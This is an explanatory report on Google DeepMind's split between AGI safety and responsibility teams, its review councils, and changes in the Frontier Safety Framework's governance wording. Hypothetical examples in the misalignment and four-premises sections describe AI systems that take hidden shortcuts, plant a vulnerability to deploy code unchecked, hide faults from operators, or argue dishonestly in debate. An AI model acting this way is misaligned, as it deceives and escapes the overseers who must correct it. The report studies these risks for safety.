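# How Google DeepMind divided AGI safety research from responsibility and ethics work

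## The teams, the risks they cover and how the division arose

Google DeepMind is Google's artificial intelligence laboratory. It grew out of DeepMind, a London company that Google bought in 2014, and it develops the Gemini models behind Google's chatbot and the AI answers in its search engine. Several of its groups have worked on preventing harm from AI. The AGI Safety and Alignment team (ASAT) does technical research on severe harms from very capable systems. Other groups have studied the ethics and social effects of AI, reviewed the laboratory's projects for responsibility, or dealt with governments.

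In early September 2026 Google moved one of these groups, the AI responsibility team, out of the laboratory and into global affairs, the part of Google that handles public policy and lobbying. The team had roughly 90 people under the vice-president Helen King. DIGITIMES's *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* (2026) described the move as part of a wider reorganization. Technical research teams stayed where they were. The arrangement matters because the group a risk is assigned to may determine whether any engineer works on it, and because the groups may differ in whether they can stop a model release or a contract.

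### The risks

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds skilled people across most cognitive tasks. A single system could reasonably be called AGI if it could keep a firm's accounts, debug its software and plan its chemists' experiments as well as good professionals do. DeepMind's AlphaGo plays the board game go better than any person, but it is not AGI because it can do nothing else. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) traces the term to a 1997 paper by Mark Gubrud. Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, coined it independently in 2001, and it became the title of a book by Ben Goertzel.

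Even within Google DeepMind, the bar for AGI varies. Burnell and colleagues propose testing a system on ten mental faculties, including memory, reasoning and social cognition, and comparing its scores with those of a representative sample of adults with at least a secondary education. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) plan for a system that matches the top one per cent of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks. Legg co-authored both papers, so the bars probably differ because measuring progress requires ordinary people as a reference point, while planning for safety requires a definite system to plan for.

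Shah and colleagues thought it plausible that powerful AI systems would exist by 2030. In Pichai and Hassabis's *The next chapter of our AI momentum*, two messages to staff from August 2026, DeepMind co-founder Demis Hassabis wrote that AGI felt close. If he is right, AGI is no longer a distant prospect, which weakens one of the older reasons for keeping AGI safety apart from work on current products.

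A system's capabilities do not determine how it will tend to behave. Burnell and colleagues treat these tendencies as a separate subject, and misalignment, in which an AI system pursues ends its developers did not intend, falls under it. Shah and colleagues give the example of developers who train a system to write code and reward it for each change that goes live. That reward fits the goal of writing good code, but it also fits the goal of simply getting changes deployed, and the system learns the second goal. At first it takes shortcuts where reviewers are unlikely to notice. Later the developers, confident in its record, give it more permissions and less supervision, and it slips in a vulnerability that lets it deploy further code with nobody checking.

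Two faults combine in this story. The reward was a poor stand-in for what the developers wanted, and researchers call it specification gaming when a system exploits such a reward. The system also pursued a wrong goal that had looked harmless in training but did damage in another situation, which is called goal misgeneralization. Shah and colleagues define misalignment more formally as harmful output that a system produces for "intrinsic reasons" its designers would not endorse, meaning reasons that lie in the model or its training and that someone could in principle find there. If a system tells a joke about death to a user at a funeral but had no way of knowing about the funeral, they class the joke as a mistake rather than misalignment.

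Misuse is a person deliberately using an AI system to cause harm. For example, an amateur might get a model to guide them through acquiring and releasing a dangerous pathogen. Because the model is doing what its user wants, the defence is to keep dangerous abilities from malicious users. Shah and colleagues propose first testing whether a model has such an ability. If it does, they would train it to refuse, monitor its use, restrict access and protect its weights (the learned numbers that make up the model) from theft. Most of the publicly known cases they cite are much more ordinary and involve manipulating information, such as deepfakes of politicians or scam calls that imitate someone's voice.

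Structural risk is harm that arises from interactions among many people, firms or AI systems, with no single one at fault. For example, if most people consulted the same AI assistant on moral questions, a society's values could become fixed on whatever the assistant favours, even if everyone chose freely and the assistant worked as designed. Correcting one user or one model would not prevent this, so Shah and colleagues leave structural risks out of their plan. They think such problems often need new norms or institutions, which an AI developer is badly placed to supply, though better alignment techniques should help whoever tries.

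Sociotechnical harm depends on how people and institutions use a system as well as on the model itself. *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues, 2023) uses misinformation as an example. Testing the model alone can show how readily it produces falsehoods, but whether anyone believes them depends on who is using the system, in what setting, and whether the application labels its output clearly. Damage to public trust in shared media depends on broader conditions, such as whether a country has authoritative fact-checking institutions. The paper therefore proposes three layers of evaluation, covering the system's capability, its interaction with people, and its effect on wider systems. The idea comes from safety engineering, where specialists in complex systems had found that testing each component separately and adding up the results was inadequate.

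The same harm can fall under more than one of these terms. Shah and colleagues warn that their own areas overlap. They list a loan system that disproportionately rejects minority applicants as misalignment, because part of the model may be changing its decision based on the applicant's protected status, though most people would call this a social harm. They place AI companions that draw people away from real relationships under structural risk, while an ethics researcher would study them as a sociotechnical problem.

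Shah and colleagues set the AGI safety plan apart by severity, limiting it to incidents that could significantly harm humanity, because developers cannot wait for one to happen before deciding how to prevent it. With most other risks, they can at least wait and correct problems as they appear. A biased loan system would therefore usually be too small a harm for the plan, even though it counts as misalignment under the paper's definition.

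### What the staff do

Alignment researchers spend much of the week on machine-learning experiments. They might train a model to help people judge answers that are too hard to check alone, search a network's internal activity for signs of what it is computing, or build a monitor that checks the reasoning a model writes out before it acts. Colleagues on the frontier-safety side of ASAT write tests for dangerous abilities. It would be unethical to ask an amateur to build a bioweapon with a model's help, so they test substitute tasks, such as whether the model helps someone pass a multiple-choice exam on synthesising a pathogen. As of early 2025, most members of ASAT chose their own projects, provided they could find enough collaborators and persuade Rohin Shah, one of the team's leaders, that the work had a decent chance of reducing risk. Frontier-safety projects were somewhat more likely to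 be assigned.

Ethics researchers also run evaluations, but they more often study people. They pick a harm, choose an observable quantity to represent it, measure that quantity, and then have to argue about what result is good enough. Weidinger and colleagues insist that this last step involves value judgements, as does the choice of what to measure. Ethics researchers might spend a week on a study of how people behave with a chatbot, a survey of harms that existing tests miss, or a comparison of how well a model serves speakers of different languages. Some of this closely resembles alignment researchers' work, but ethics researchers are mainly interested in what happens after the model has produced its answer.

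Responsibility reviewers evaluate other people's projects, such as a research group's new line of work or a proposed outside partnership. They check the plans against the AI Principles, Google's published rules for its AI work, and advise the teams. According to the laboratory's own account as of March 2026, Google DeepMind's *Responsibility & Safety*, a council co-chaired by King and the chief operating officer, Lila Ibrahim, was responsible for this evaluation. King's team also did its own testing and research.

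Policy staff explain the company's work to officials, lobby on draft laws, and maintain relations with civil society and industry bodies such as the Frontier Model Forum, which Google DeepMind and other developers set up in 2023. They depend on the technical teams for concrete work to discuss. For example, ASAT helped produce Google's Frontier Safety Framework, the company's published procedure for finding and reducing severe risks from its strongest models, and policy staff use it as an example when governments are deciding what to ask of developers. Some people don't fit neatly into any of these four groups. Allan Dafoe, who leads research on AI governance, was also among ASAT's leaders in early 2025.

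### Separate beginnings

DeepMind's founders were interested in AGI safety from the company's start in 2010, when the subject was close to disreputable among AI researchers. Ethics oversight came with Google's purchase of the company in January 2014, when press reports said the founders had made an ethics board a condition of the sale. Google never published a list of the board's members, and no decision by the board is on the public record. The promise of a board is some evidence of what the founders wanted, but very little evidence of an outside check on the technology.

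The technical safety team dates from 2016. It worked within machine learning and studied how learning systems might behave in ways their designers did not want. In October 2017 DeepMind set up a separate unit, DeepMind Ethics and Society, to study AI's effects on the public and the moral questions it raises. The division followed academic disciplines, which made sense at the time. DeepMind had no chatbot with hundreds of millions of users for the two groups to disagree about, and researchers could work on reward functions for years without needing to know what sociologists thought about fairness.

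A longer dispute was over control of DeepMind. In May 2021 the Wall Street Journal reported that DeepMind's leaders had spent years negotiating for a more independent legal structure and that Google had ended the talks. DeepMind responded that it had explored various structures within Alphabet, Google's parent company, and that it kept its operational autonomy. The ethics board in the Journal's report was the Advanced Technology Review Council, which was reportedly Google's highest review board and so belonged to Google rather than DeepMind. After 2021, therefore, any check DeepMind's staff had on its technology was granted by Google, which could change it.

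### The 2023 merger and the 2024 safety organization

In April 2023 Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain, the AI team in Google Research that had done much of the company's own work on neural networks. Alba and Love (2023) reported in *Playing catch up in A.I., Google merges its DeepMind and Brain research* that people inside the company had typically seen DeepMind as a group working on ideas that might have no direct use in Google's products. That was about to change, because OpenAI's ChatGPT had left Google trying to catch up, and Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, wanted the combined unit to move faster.

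Hassabis took charge of Google DeepMind. In his memo to staff, which the company published as *Announcing Google DeepMind*, he named a vice-president for product and a new member of the research leadership, and announced a scientific board under Koray Kavukcuoglu to oversee research. He wrote of building AI safely and responsibly, but named nobody to lead safety or ethics. A memo on the day of a merger is weak evidence of priorities, and existing teams may have carried on under the same heads, but it does show which appointments the new management thought urgent enough to announce.

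Google Research kept its responsible-AI staff. James Manyika, Google's senior vice-president for technology and society, took over the division, and Alba and Love list responsible AI among the subjects it would keep working on, along with privacy and security, quantum computing, health and climate. Jeff Dean, who had led Google's AI research, became chief scientist and, according to two people familiar with the matter, gave up managing large teams. The engineers building Google's largest models now answered to Hassabis, while the Google Research specialists in responsible AI answered to Manyika. The change came just after Google workers told Bloomberg that the company was making compromises on misinformation and other harms in its rush to catch up with ChatGPT.

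But the merged laboratory also had its own ethics researchers. The Weidinger paper from October 2023 lists thirteen authors, all with Google DeepMind as their affiliation. For about a year, Google therefore had people working on responsible AI in two places, only one of which was in the unit that trained the models.

The merger also changed the problems the safety researchers faced, because their laboratory now made Google's main AI product and was responsible for its failures. In February 2024 Google DeepMind announced an organization named AI Safety and Alignment, led by Anca Dragan, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, who had worked on safety at Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving car company. The organization combined existing teams with a new one. WinBuzzer's *Google DeepMind Unveils New AI Safety and Alignment Organization* described the new team as focused on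 AGI safety and said it would work alongside the Scalable Alignment team in London on controlling systems more capable than any that then existed.

The same organization had to build safeguards for Gemini. Its tasks included stopping the models from giving misleading medical advice and from amplifying bias and injustice. The announcement came amid public worry over deepfakes and false information in the American presidential election. According to WinBuzzer, the remedies Dragan had in mind were models that account for bias in their training data, monitoring that catches failures as they happen, and dialogues that ask the user to confirm a crucial decision. These remedies would be useful even without AGI. Dragan's staff could work on superintelligence or on a chatbot's advice about medicines, and both kinds of work came under the label "safety".

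ASAT emerged from the older Alignment and Scalable Alignment teams, with Dragan as one of its leaders and Legg as its executive sponsor. It handled the risk of severe harms, while other staff handled Gemini's everyday failures. By then, the work was divided within the safety organization as well as between safety and responsibility.

### Where each function sat

Responsibility staff later moved twice. In April 2024 Pichai brought Google Research's responsible-AI teams into Google DeepMind, and in September 2026 King's team moved from Google DeepMind to global affairs. The table shows these moves alongside the functions that stayed. Its last column is the least certain, because press reports of the 2026 reorganization focus on King's team and leave it unclear where several neighbouring groups now sit.

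| Function | After the April 2023 merger | After April 2024 | After September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical research on AGI safety | Google DeepMind | Google DeepMind, chiefly in ASAT | Google DeepMind |
| Safeguards for Gemini | Google DeepMind | Google DeepMind, in the AI Safety and Alignment organization | Google DeepMind, so far as is known |
| Ethics and social research | Google DeepMind | Google DeepMind | King's studies of chatbot users in global affairs; other ethics research unclear |
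| King's responsibility staff | Google DeepMind | Google DeepMind | Global affairs |
| Responsible-AI teams from Google Research | Google Research, under Manyika | Google DeepMind | Unclear |
| Companywide lobbying and public policy | Global affairs | Global affairs | Global affairs |

Google DeepMind also has a new head. Weeks before the transfer, Hassabis gave up day-to-day management to become its chair and chief scientist of Alphabet, as he and Pichai told staff. Kavukcuoglu, who reports to Pichai, replaced him and is in charge of frontier research and of both developing Gemini and selling it to the public through the Gemini app.

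King's team worked on both catastrophic risks and everyday harms, so the table does not show a simple split in which the first stayed in the laboratory and the second went to the policy department. Blueprint for Free Speech's *Google shakeup sparks fears over AI safety*, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that the team tested models for nuclear, biological and chemical risks and studied how people interact with chatbots, including the psychological effects. DIGITIMES also reports concern among staff that the move could weaken the team's ability to spot cybersecurity threats in new models. Its headline calls the group an "AI safety team", although the word in the team's name is "responsibility".

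People on both sides of the division clearly knew that their subjects overlapped. Biological weapons and cyberattacks are also standard examples of misuse in the plan by Shah and colleagues, and the Frontier Safety Framework exists largely to deal with them. On the responsibility side, the capability layer that Weidinger and colleagues propose covers advanced abilities that pose safety hazards, along with stereotypes and factual errors. *Holistic Safety and Responsibility Evaluations of Advanced AI Models* (2024), by staff of Google DeepMind and Google Research, says that similar methods and institutions serve for both established and emerging harms, and cautions against working in silos.

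How they divided the weapons tests is harder to establish. ASAT may have designed tests that King's staff then ran, or each group may have run its own on different models or at different stages. Google DeepMind could fairly quickly replace what it lost in September 2026 if ASAT had the expertise and the responsibility team mainly supplied staff. If the responsibility team had the expertise, the laboratory now depends on a policy department for part of its knowledge of what its models can do.

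## Which councils review models and what powers they have

Regardless of who tests a model for dangerous abilities, the results matter only if someone can act on them. A body inside a company can have one of three powers over a release. An advisory body makes a recommendation, and the people in charge of the model decide whether to follow it. A body with approval power must agree before the model can be released. A body with a veto can stop the release without persuading those who want it.

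A committee that approves model releases has a veto only if the chief executive can't overrule it and product teams can't take the same request to a different committee. A team with a seat on the committee may have less power than the committee itself. For example, if a committee decides by majority and has eight members from product teams and one from a safety team, the safety team can only advise, because the other members can outvote it. Google has published very little about who sits on the body that approves its releases, how that body reaches decisions and who can overturn them, all of which one would need to know to tell whether a group there has a veto.

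### The five bodies

The table lists the main bodies in Google's published accounts of how it oversees its models. Google draws up "response plans" when tests suggest a model is close to a dangerous level of ability.

| Body | Known members | Remit | Published power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responsibility and Safety Council (RSC) | Senior leaders of Google DeepMind, in rotation; Lila Ibrahim and Helen King as co-chairs in March 2026 | Research, projects and collaborations, judged against the AI Principles | Advice; possible approver of response plans in 2025 |
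| AGI Safety Council | Shane Legg, who leads it | Extreme risks from AGI | Advice; possible approver of response plans in 2025 |
| Google's Trust and Compliance Council | Unknown | Unknown | Possible approver of response plans in 2025 |
| Launch Review forum | Unknown | Releases of models | Approval |
| AGI Futures Council | Senior Google managers and Alphabet directors | Long-term opportunities and risks of AGI | Advice |

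Google DeepMind's *2023 UK AI Safety Summit Response* (2023), a letter answering questions from the British government, gives the fullest account of how the RSC works. Before the council considered a model, a team of responsibility specialists worked with the researchers who wanted to build or update it. If the model might pose risks, they carried out a standard Ethics and Safety Assessment, which they revised during development. It set out specific risks and benefits, how each might come about, and how the researchers planned to address the risks. The RSC then reviewed the assessment and the model's test results and made an advisory recommendation on whether to proceed with further development or release, and on what conditions.

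By then the council had been meeting regularly for more than five years. TNW's *Inside Google DeepMind's approach to AI safety* (2023) described an internal review committee, probably the RSC, whose members included machine-learning researchers, engineers, ethicists, safety and security specialists, and policy staff. Senior leaders who review the laboratory's projects presumably also manage some of them, so the council's advice may often have been decisive, but the published account includes no rule requiring project teams to follow it.

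*Deepening our partnership with the UK AI Security Institute* (Isaac and Larter, December 2025) states that the RSC implements technical and policy safeguards as well as reviewing assessments. A council that can add safeguards does more than advise, but it may still be unable to refuse a release. In March 2026, Google DeepMind again described the council as evaluating and advising.

The AGI Safety Council is also advisory. *Taking a responsible path to AGI* (Dragan, Shah and colleagues, 2025) says that the council analyses AGI risks, recommends safety measures and works with the RSC to evaluate AGI projects. It names only one member, Legg. Because he is also ASAT's executive sponsor, the technical safety team has an obvious route to the council, but by this description the council can only give the team recommendations.

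Almost nothing is known about Google's Trust and Compliance Council. One version of the Frontier Safety Framework mentions it without describing its members or duties. The council belongs to Google rather than Google DeepMind, so that version allowed people outside the laboratory to approve the plan for a Google DeepMind model.

Only the Launch Review forum clearly has the power to approve models. According to Google's *Progress Report* (2026), it reviews model launches at Google DeepMind and "approves model releases". Applications built on the models go through other channels, including central risk reviews and their own launch forums. The Launch Review forum could therefore approve a model even if a chatbot that used it failed a separate review.

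It is unknown whether the forum can veto a release. Google has not explained who sits on it, how it votes or who hears appeals. A single safety specialist might be able to stop a release, or the forum might include no safety specialists. Kavukcuoglu, who is the laboratory's new head and responsible for Gemini, might chair the forum or have no role in it. It is also unclear whether he could overrule a veto.

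The AGI Futures Council has the most powerful members but one of the weakest formal roles. Its members include Alphabet directors and senior Google managers, who could between them stop almost any project. As a council, however, they only make recommendations to the board and management, to which they themselves belong. Google lists the council's topics as spreading the benefits of AGI, technical safety and security priorities, ambitious scientific projects, and national and international standards, and does not mention individual releases.

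In the same passage, Google describes its governance forums without mentioning the RSC or the AGI Safety Council, although the laboratory's website still described both a month later. The passage also omits the Responsible AI Council, which included senior executives and, according to the 2023 letter, assessed new and high-risk issues in developing and releasing models. Google may have replaced or renamed that council, or the passage may be incomplete.

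Google does not appear to have announced who has chaired the RSC since September 2026. The last known description of the council called Ibrahim chief operating officer in March, although EXAME's *Progresso com responsabilidade* (2026) reported that she had already taken a new post in January, helping to prepare the world for rapid progress in AI. In October, NDTV Profit's *AI Regulation Must Balance Safety With Innovation* described her as Google DeepMind's chief AI readiness officer. She could still co-chair the council in that job.

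It is harder to tell whether King is still co-chair, since she and her team moved to global affairs in September. If she is, an executive from the policy department helps lead the review of the laboratory's research. Otherwise, the responsibility team no longer co-chairs the council.

### How the Framework's wording changed

The clearest published condition on a release is in the Frontier Safety Framework, which is built around Critical Capability Levels (CCLs). These are levels of ability at which a model could pose a heightened risk of severe harm if its developer took no steps to reduce that risk. Google tests its strongest models to see how close they are to each CCL, and sets alert thresholds slightly below the CCLs to leave time to respond.

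Google DeepMind considered a stricter procedure before it wrote the Framework. In its 2023 letter to the British government, it described an idea for placing each new model in a risk category before training, based on how well it expected the model to perform. Developers who wanted looser safeguards would have had to submit the model to an expert committee and justify the change. None of the four published versions of the Framework includes such a committee.

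Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 1.0*, from May 2024, has no governance section and names no decision-makers. Its acknowledgements list the leaders who oversaw the work, including Legg and Anca Dragan from AGI safety and King from responsibility. Both sides therefore helped produce the rules, but this did not give either side a vote on how to apply them.

Under version 1.0, Google DeepMind aimed to test its models after every three months of fine-tuning and every time "effective compute" grew sixfold. (Effective compute combines a model's size, its training data, the computing power used and improvements in algorithms.) If a model reached a threshold before suitable safeguards were ready, the laboratory would either put further deployment or development on hold or add procedures such as more precise tests. The fixed schedule left less for a committee to decide, but somebody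 would still have had to choose between a pause and extra procedures, and version 1.0 does not identify who.

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 2.0*, published in February 2025, introduced the councils' role in reviewing models. When a model reached an alert threshold, "appropriate corporate governance bodies" would review and approve the response plan. The framework names the AGI Safety Council, the RSC and Google's Trust and Compliance Council as examples, but does not require all three to review each plan.

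Under this wording, none of the three councils has a required vote, because "and/or" allows the plan to go to any one of them, any two, or all three. The RSC, for example, would have no vote if the plan went only to the AGI Safety Council, the Trust and Compliance Council, or both.

The words "such as" loosen the rule further by making the three councils examples, so Google could send a plan to a fourth body and still comply. Whoever decided which bodies were "appropriate" may have had more influence than any of the councils, and version 2.0 does not identify that person either.

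Google could have written that every plan needed approval from both the RSC and the AGI Safety Council. It may have had ordinary reasons not to. A plan about stolen model weights needs different expertise from one about biological weapons, and large companies often rename or merge their committees. All three councils may have approved every plan in practice, but Google's rules allowed it to approve one without consulting the RSC.

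Version 2.0 separately required a safety case for release, meaning a written argument, with evidence, that the safeguards had reduced a model's risks to an acceptable level. Google could make a model generally available only after "the appropriate corporate governance body" had found the safety case adequate for each CCL the model had reached. The text does not name a council here, even as an example. The commitment to pause also became weaker, as a response plan now "may involve" putting deployment or development on hold. The AGI Safety Council got one task of its own, which was to periodically review how Google was implementing the Framework. It could presumably criticize what it found, but the text does not give it the power to stop a release as a result.

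Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 3.0* (2025), published in September, dropped the councils' names, which had been in use for less than eight months. An "appropriate governance function" now judges safety cases, and "appropriate corporate governance bodies" review updates to the Framework. Google replaced the AGI Safety Council's periodic review with a promise to assess at least once a year whether it is following the Framework. It also removed the requirement for someone to approve the response plan and the sentence about putting deployment or development on hold.

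In its announcement of version 3.0, Google DeepMind (2025) wrote that it had sharpened the definitions of CCLs to identify the threats that needed the most rigorous governance. iTnews' *Google's revised AI safety framework adds manipulation protection* attributes the announcement to John "Four" Flynn, King and Dragan, who led security and privacy, responsibility, and AI safety and alignment respectively. King and Dragan thus endorsed a procedure in which neither had a stated role.

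Some of the rules became stricter, even though it had become harder to tell who would give approval. Version 2.0 required an approved safety case only before general availability, whereas version 3.0 required one for all releases outside Google. For models that could greatly speed up AI research, version 3.0 also required one for large-scale use within the company.

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 3.1* (April 2026) does not bring back the councils. It was still the latest version listed on the laboratory's web page, *The Frontier Safety Framework*, in late July. Its main addition is the tracked capability level (TCL), a lower threshold for harm that would be significant but not severe. A model that reaches a TCL needs an assessment of the risk that remains after safeguards, and the governance function must accept that risk before release. Only a model that reaches a CCL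 needs a full safety case.

Version 3.1 also has a new three-sentence governance section. In it, Google states that it has a comprehensive governance structure, responsibilities allocated at every level, and legal, compliance and safety reviews with procedures for escalating problems. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, by a reviewer at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organization, calls the section thin. It describes the update as an improvement overall, but says the update leaves open who can block a deployment and what happens when teams inside the company disagree. The lack of a rule for disagreements is a serious omission, because a veto matters only when people disagree.

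The name "Google DeepMind" had disappeared from the body of the Framework by version 3.0, and version 3.1 refers to "Google". The GovAI reviewer also noticed this change, but described it as new in version 3.1. It may have a legal explanation, because the reviewer sees the Framework partly as a way for Google to meet its regulatory obligations, which could apply to the whole company.

The "appropriate governance function" could be the Launch Review forum, a compliance committee elsewhere in Google or a group in global affairs. Because it does not have to be inside the laboratory, Google would not have had to change the Framework when King's team moved.

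Outsiders cannot check whether the right body approved a release if the procedure doesn't name that body. Leaving the names out is defensible, because a procedure that depends on named councils goes out of date at the next reorganization, and Google had a large one within five months of publishing version 3.1. Staff may also have internal documents that spell out exactly who decides. Google could keep the names current by publishing a separate list of decision-makers and revising it when people move.

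### A model that reaches a weapons threshold

Suppose Google has trained a new Gemini model and wants to release it to the public. The model can guide people with modest resources through making a chemical weapon, well enough to add to the expected harm from such attacks on a severe scale. This capability roughly matches version 3.1's CCL for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The model would then go through the Framework's five steps.

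In the first step, risk identification, Google decides which kinds of harm to look for. Weapons are already on its list, and staff have written scenarios in which a model could contribute to an attack. They draw on their own expertise, outside research and what they know about the model. The text uses only "we" when describing this step, so it is unclear which team or council could add or remove a risk.

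In the second step, inherent risk assessment, Google judges how dangerous the model would be without special safeguards. It does this before the first external release of any new frontier model. Testers give the model the tools and computing power that a real user might have and run evaluations based on the scenarios. The invented model passes the alert threshold. After further analysis, perhaps with help from outside experts, Google concludes that it has reached the CCL.

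The text does not identify who draws this conclusion. If the testers had decided that the model reached neither the CCL nor the lower TCL, its risk would have counted as acceptable under version 3.1. The Framework would then have required neither a safety case nor a review by the governance function. The Launch Review forum would still have considered the release, but without a finding that the model was dangerous. The people who interpret the tests may therefore have as much influence as those who approve the safety case.

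Google has more discretion over updates to existing models. It repeats the full assessment only if the new version is materially more capable and Google believes the difference could undermine its reasons for accepting the risk. It can also skip the assessment for a small private release, such as one to a few trusted testers, if the governance function finds the risk acceptable even if the model has reached the threshold. This is the first point in the five steps where the text requires a decision from a particular body, but the text does not name that body.

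In the third step, risk mitigation, Google makes a response plan, adds the usual defences against misuse and fixes jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around the safeguards. To protect the weights of a model at this CCL, Google recommends a security level based on a standard from RAND, an American research institute, with extra measures against insiders and well-resourced non-state groups. These measures might include background checks and an insider-threat team. Google can also judge weaker protection adequate, for example if it matches what other developers apply to similar models. Under version 2.0, a governance body had to approve the response plan, but version 3.1 does not require anyone's approval.

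In the fourth step, residual risk assessment, Google estimates how much danger remains and, because the model has reached a CCL, adds a safety case. This might include evidence that specialists spent several weeks trying to extract a complete set of instructions and failed, and that monitoring caught almost all of their attempts. It might also include the argument that Google's release would add little risk because a competitor's public model has the same ability and weaker safeguards. Version 3.1 explicitly allows this comparison. The argument is fair for a single release, but if every developer relied on it, the least careful one would set the standard for the rest. The text does not specify who writes the safety case or whether they must be independent of the team that wants to release the model.

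In the fifth step, the "appropriate governance function" decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable, and the model can be released to the public only if it is. This power of approval makes the clause the strongest in the Framework. The function may be the Launch Review forum, which Google says approves releases, but neither document connects the two.

The standard for the decision is also loose. Google sets no numerical limit on risk, acknowledges that its assessments will often be partly subjective, and wants safeguards to balance safety with innovation. The Framework has no rule for whether either council must be consulted, or for which view should prevail if the AGI Safety Council thinks a model is too dangerous but the Responsibility and Safety Council thinks its safeguards are sufficient.

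For weapons risks, the approval covers only releases outside the company, so Google's own employees might already be using the model by then. Google DeepMind considers its background checks and access controls enough to deal with misuse by insiders. For models that could automate AI research or evade human oversight, the governance function must also approve high-risk internal uses, such as having a model build the company's security systems, because a misaligned model could do damage even if it is never released publicly.

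After release, Google watches for incidents and may revise its safeguards. It sends any material change to the safety case back to the governance function. If it finds that the model has reached a Critical Capability Level (CCL) and poses an unmitigated and material risk to public safety, it aims to share relevant information with the appropriate government authorities. The Framework does not require Google to withdraw the model.

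## The case for a separate AGI safety team

One small team, ASAT, did much of the early work on the Framework. Its leaders' reasons for their work also support keeping such a team separate from the staff who deal with a chatbot's everyday failures. They have not set out this case in one place, but Shane Legg, Rohin Shah, Anca Dragan and their colleagues have made four points that support it in papers, posts and interviews: severe risks need methods that present harms do not, the work must begin before the harm is visible, urgent product problems would otherwise take up the staff's time, and specialists inside the laboratory can get safeguards adopted.

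### ASAT's aims and growth

Shah and Farquhar (2026), in *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)*, call ASAT the main group at Google DeepMind working directly on technical approaches to existential risk, which usually means the risk of human extinction or permanent ruin for humanity. Farquhar and Shah (2026), in *We're hiring! (July 2026)*, say the team covers more severe harms from more advanced AI than the rest of the laboratory does. They typically have in mind a system with roughly human intelligence that works so fast that it dramatically speeds up progress, rather than a superintelligence.

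The team works on AGI alignment and frontier safety. AGI alignment covers how to supervise very capable systems and get them to pursue the goals their developers intend. It includes interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model. Frontier safety covers the Frontier Safety Framework and the tests for dangerous abilities.

*AGI Safety and Alignment at Google DeepMind* (Shah, Farquhar and Dragan, 2024) lists the leaders in 2024 as Dragan, Shah, Allan Dafoe and Dave Orr, with Legg as executive sponsor. ASAT was part of Dragan's wider organization, alongside Gemini Safety, which did safety training for the then-current models, and Voices of All in Alignment, which worked on techniques for accommodating different values and viewpoints. The July 2026 hiring post names only Shah as the team's leader.

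ASAT grew by 39 per cent in 2023 and by another 37 per cent in about the first eight months of 2024, nearly doubling in under two years. It then had between 30 and 50 people, depending on who counted as a member. In July 2026 the team was hiring in all its research areas but gave no newer growth figure. By then frontier safety had spread to many teams across Google, so ASAT's size had become a poor measure of how much work the company was doing on severe risks.

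### What the 2025 plan covers

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, the team's plan from April 2025, divides risks into misuse, misalignment, mistakes and structural risks. Shah and colleagues group the risks by the defences each requires rather than by the damage it does. They split "loss of control", for example, across three of these categories. It counts as misuse if someone deliberately sets an AI system loose, misalignment if the system escapes human control without anyone intending it, and a structural risk if people gradually hand over their decisions to AI.

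The same blackout could fall under any of the four areas, depending on its cause. Suppose AI systems help run a country's electricity grid, and a hacker gets a chatbot to help attack the control software. This is misuse, and ASAT would try to keep the hacker from getting that help. Now suppose nobody attacks the grid, but the AI agent running it has learned that its operators judge it by how few faults it reports. It hides a failing line from them, even though it knows they would want to be told. This is misalignment, which the plan also covers.

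In the paper's example of a mistake, an AI agent does not know that a transmission line needs maintenance, so it overloads the line and burns it out. Shah and colleagues leave mistakes out of the plan because there is no adversary, human or artificial, trying to get around the defences. Ordinary safety engineering, such as testing, has already made severe harm from human mistakes extremely unlikely, and they expect it to work about as well for AI. To reduce mistakes, they suggest making systems more capable, keeping them out of situations with extreme stakes, having a separate program check that each action is safe, and releasing systems in stages.

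A structural risk could arise if ten power companies' agents all cut spare capacity because their competitors were doing so. Each agent would be doing what its owner wanted, and each company could cope if the others had kept their reserves, but the grid would collapse in a heatwave. Retraining one agent would not prevent this, but a rule on minimum reserves might. The plan leaves such rules to others, but if developers learn to align a model to any target they choose, a regulator could require models to follow rules that are hard to define precisely. Axios' *It's time to start preparing for AGI, Google says* quotes Legg as saying that AGI "can and should be regulated".

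The plan wouldn't cover even the hacker or the deceptive agent if they caused only a local power cut. A fatal self-driving car crash doesn't count as severe harm either, because human drivers regularly cause fatal crashes. Shah and colleagues leave the exact threshold open and think society, rather than Google DeepMind, should decide it.

The plan calls governance "equally if not more important" than the technical work. One reason is that safeguards against misuse achieve little if only one developer adopts them, since an attacker can switch to a competitor's model.

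### The four premises

For most risks, Shah and colleagues favour correcting problems as they appear. They call this strategy "observe and mitigate" and warn that premature safeguards and regulations can backfire. The strategy does not work for severe harms. Manhattan Project scientists, for example, worried that a nuclear weapon might ignite the atmosphere, and they had to rule this out by theoretical analysis.

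Severe risks also call for different techniques. If a chatbot gives bad medical advice, a doctor can mark the answer as wrong, and developers can train the model on many such judgments. This stops working once a system is better than the people judging it. Dragan and colleagues give the example of AlphaGo's Move 37, whose strength even expert go players did not recognize at first. ASAT's response is amplified oversight, which uses AI to help people judge AI. In one version, called debate, two copies of a model try to show a human judge the flaws in each other's answers. The judge might never find a subtle error alone but could understand it once the other copy explained it.

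Debate is not yet a proven safeguard. In experiments that Shah, Farquhar and Dragan described in 2024, weaker models judged the debates. On tasks where the debaters had no information the judges lacked, hearing a debate did not make the judges more accurate. The arguments seemed good, but the judges were poor at assessing them. A dishonest debater can also break an easy problem into many hard pieces, so its opponent can't tell which piece contains the error. ASAT has since published a version of debate in which the opponent estimates how likely each piece is to be true. The dishonest debater must then say which estimate is unreasonable, but it can't because it has made the pieces too obscure.

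The premise about methods is convincing for misalignment, because fixing a rude chatbot does not require research like this. It is weaker for misuse, since the plan's defences work against scammers as well as terrorists. Dragan and colleagues also accept that studying present-day harms improves understanding of severe ones.

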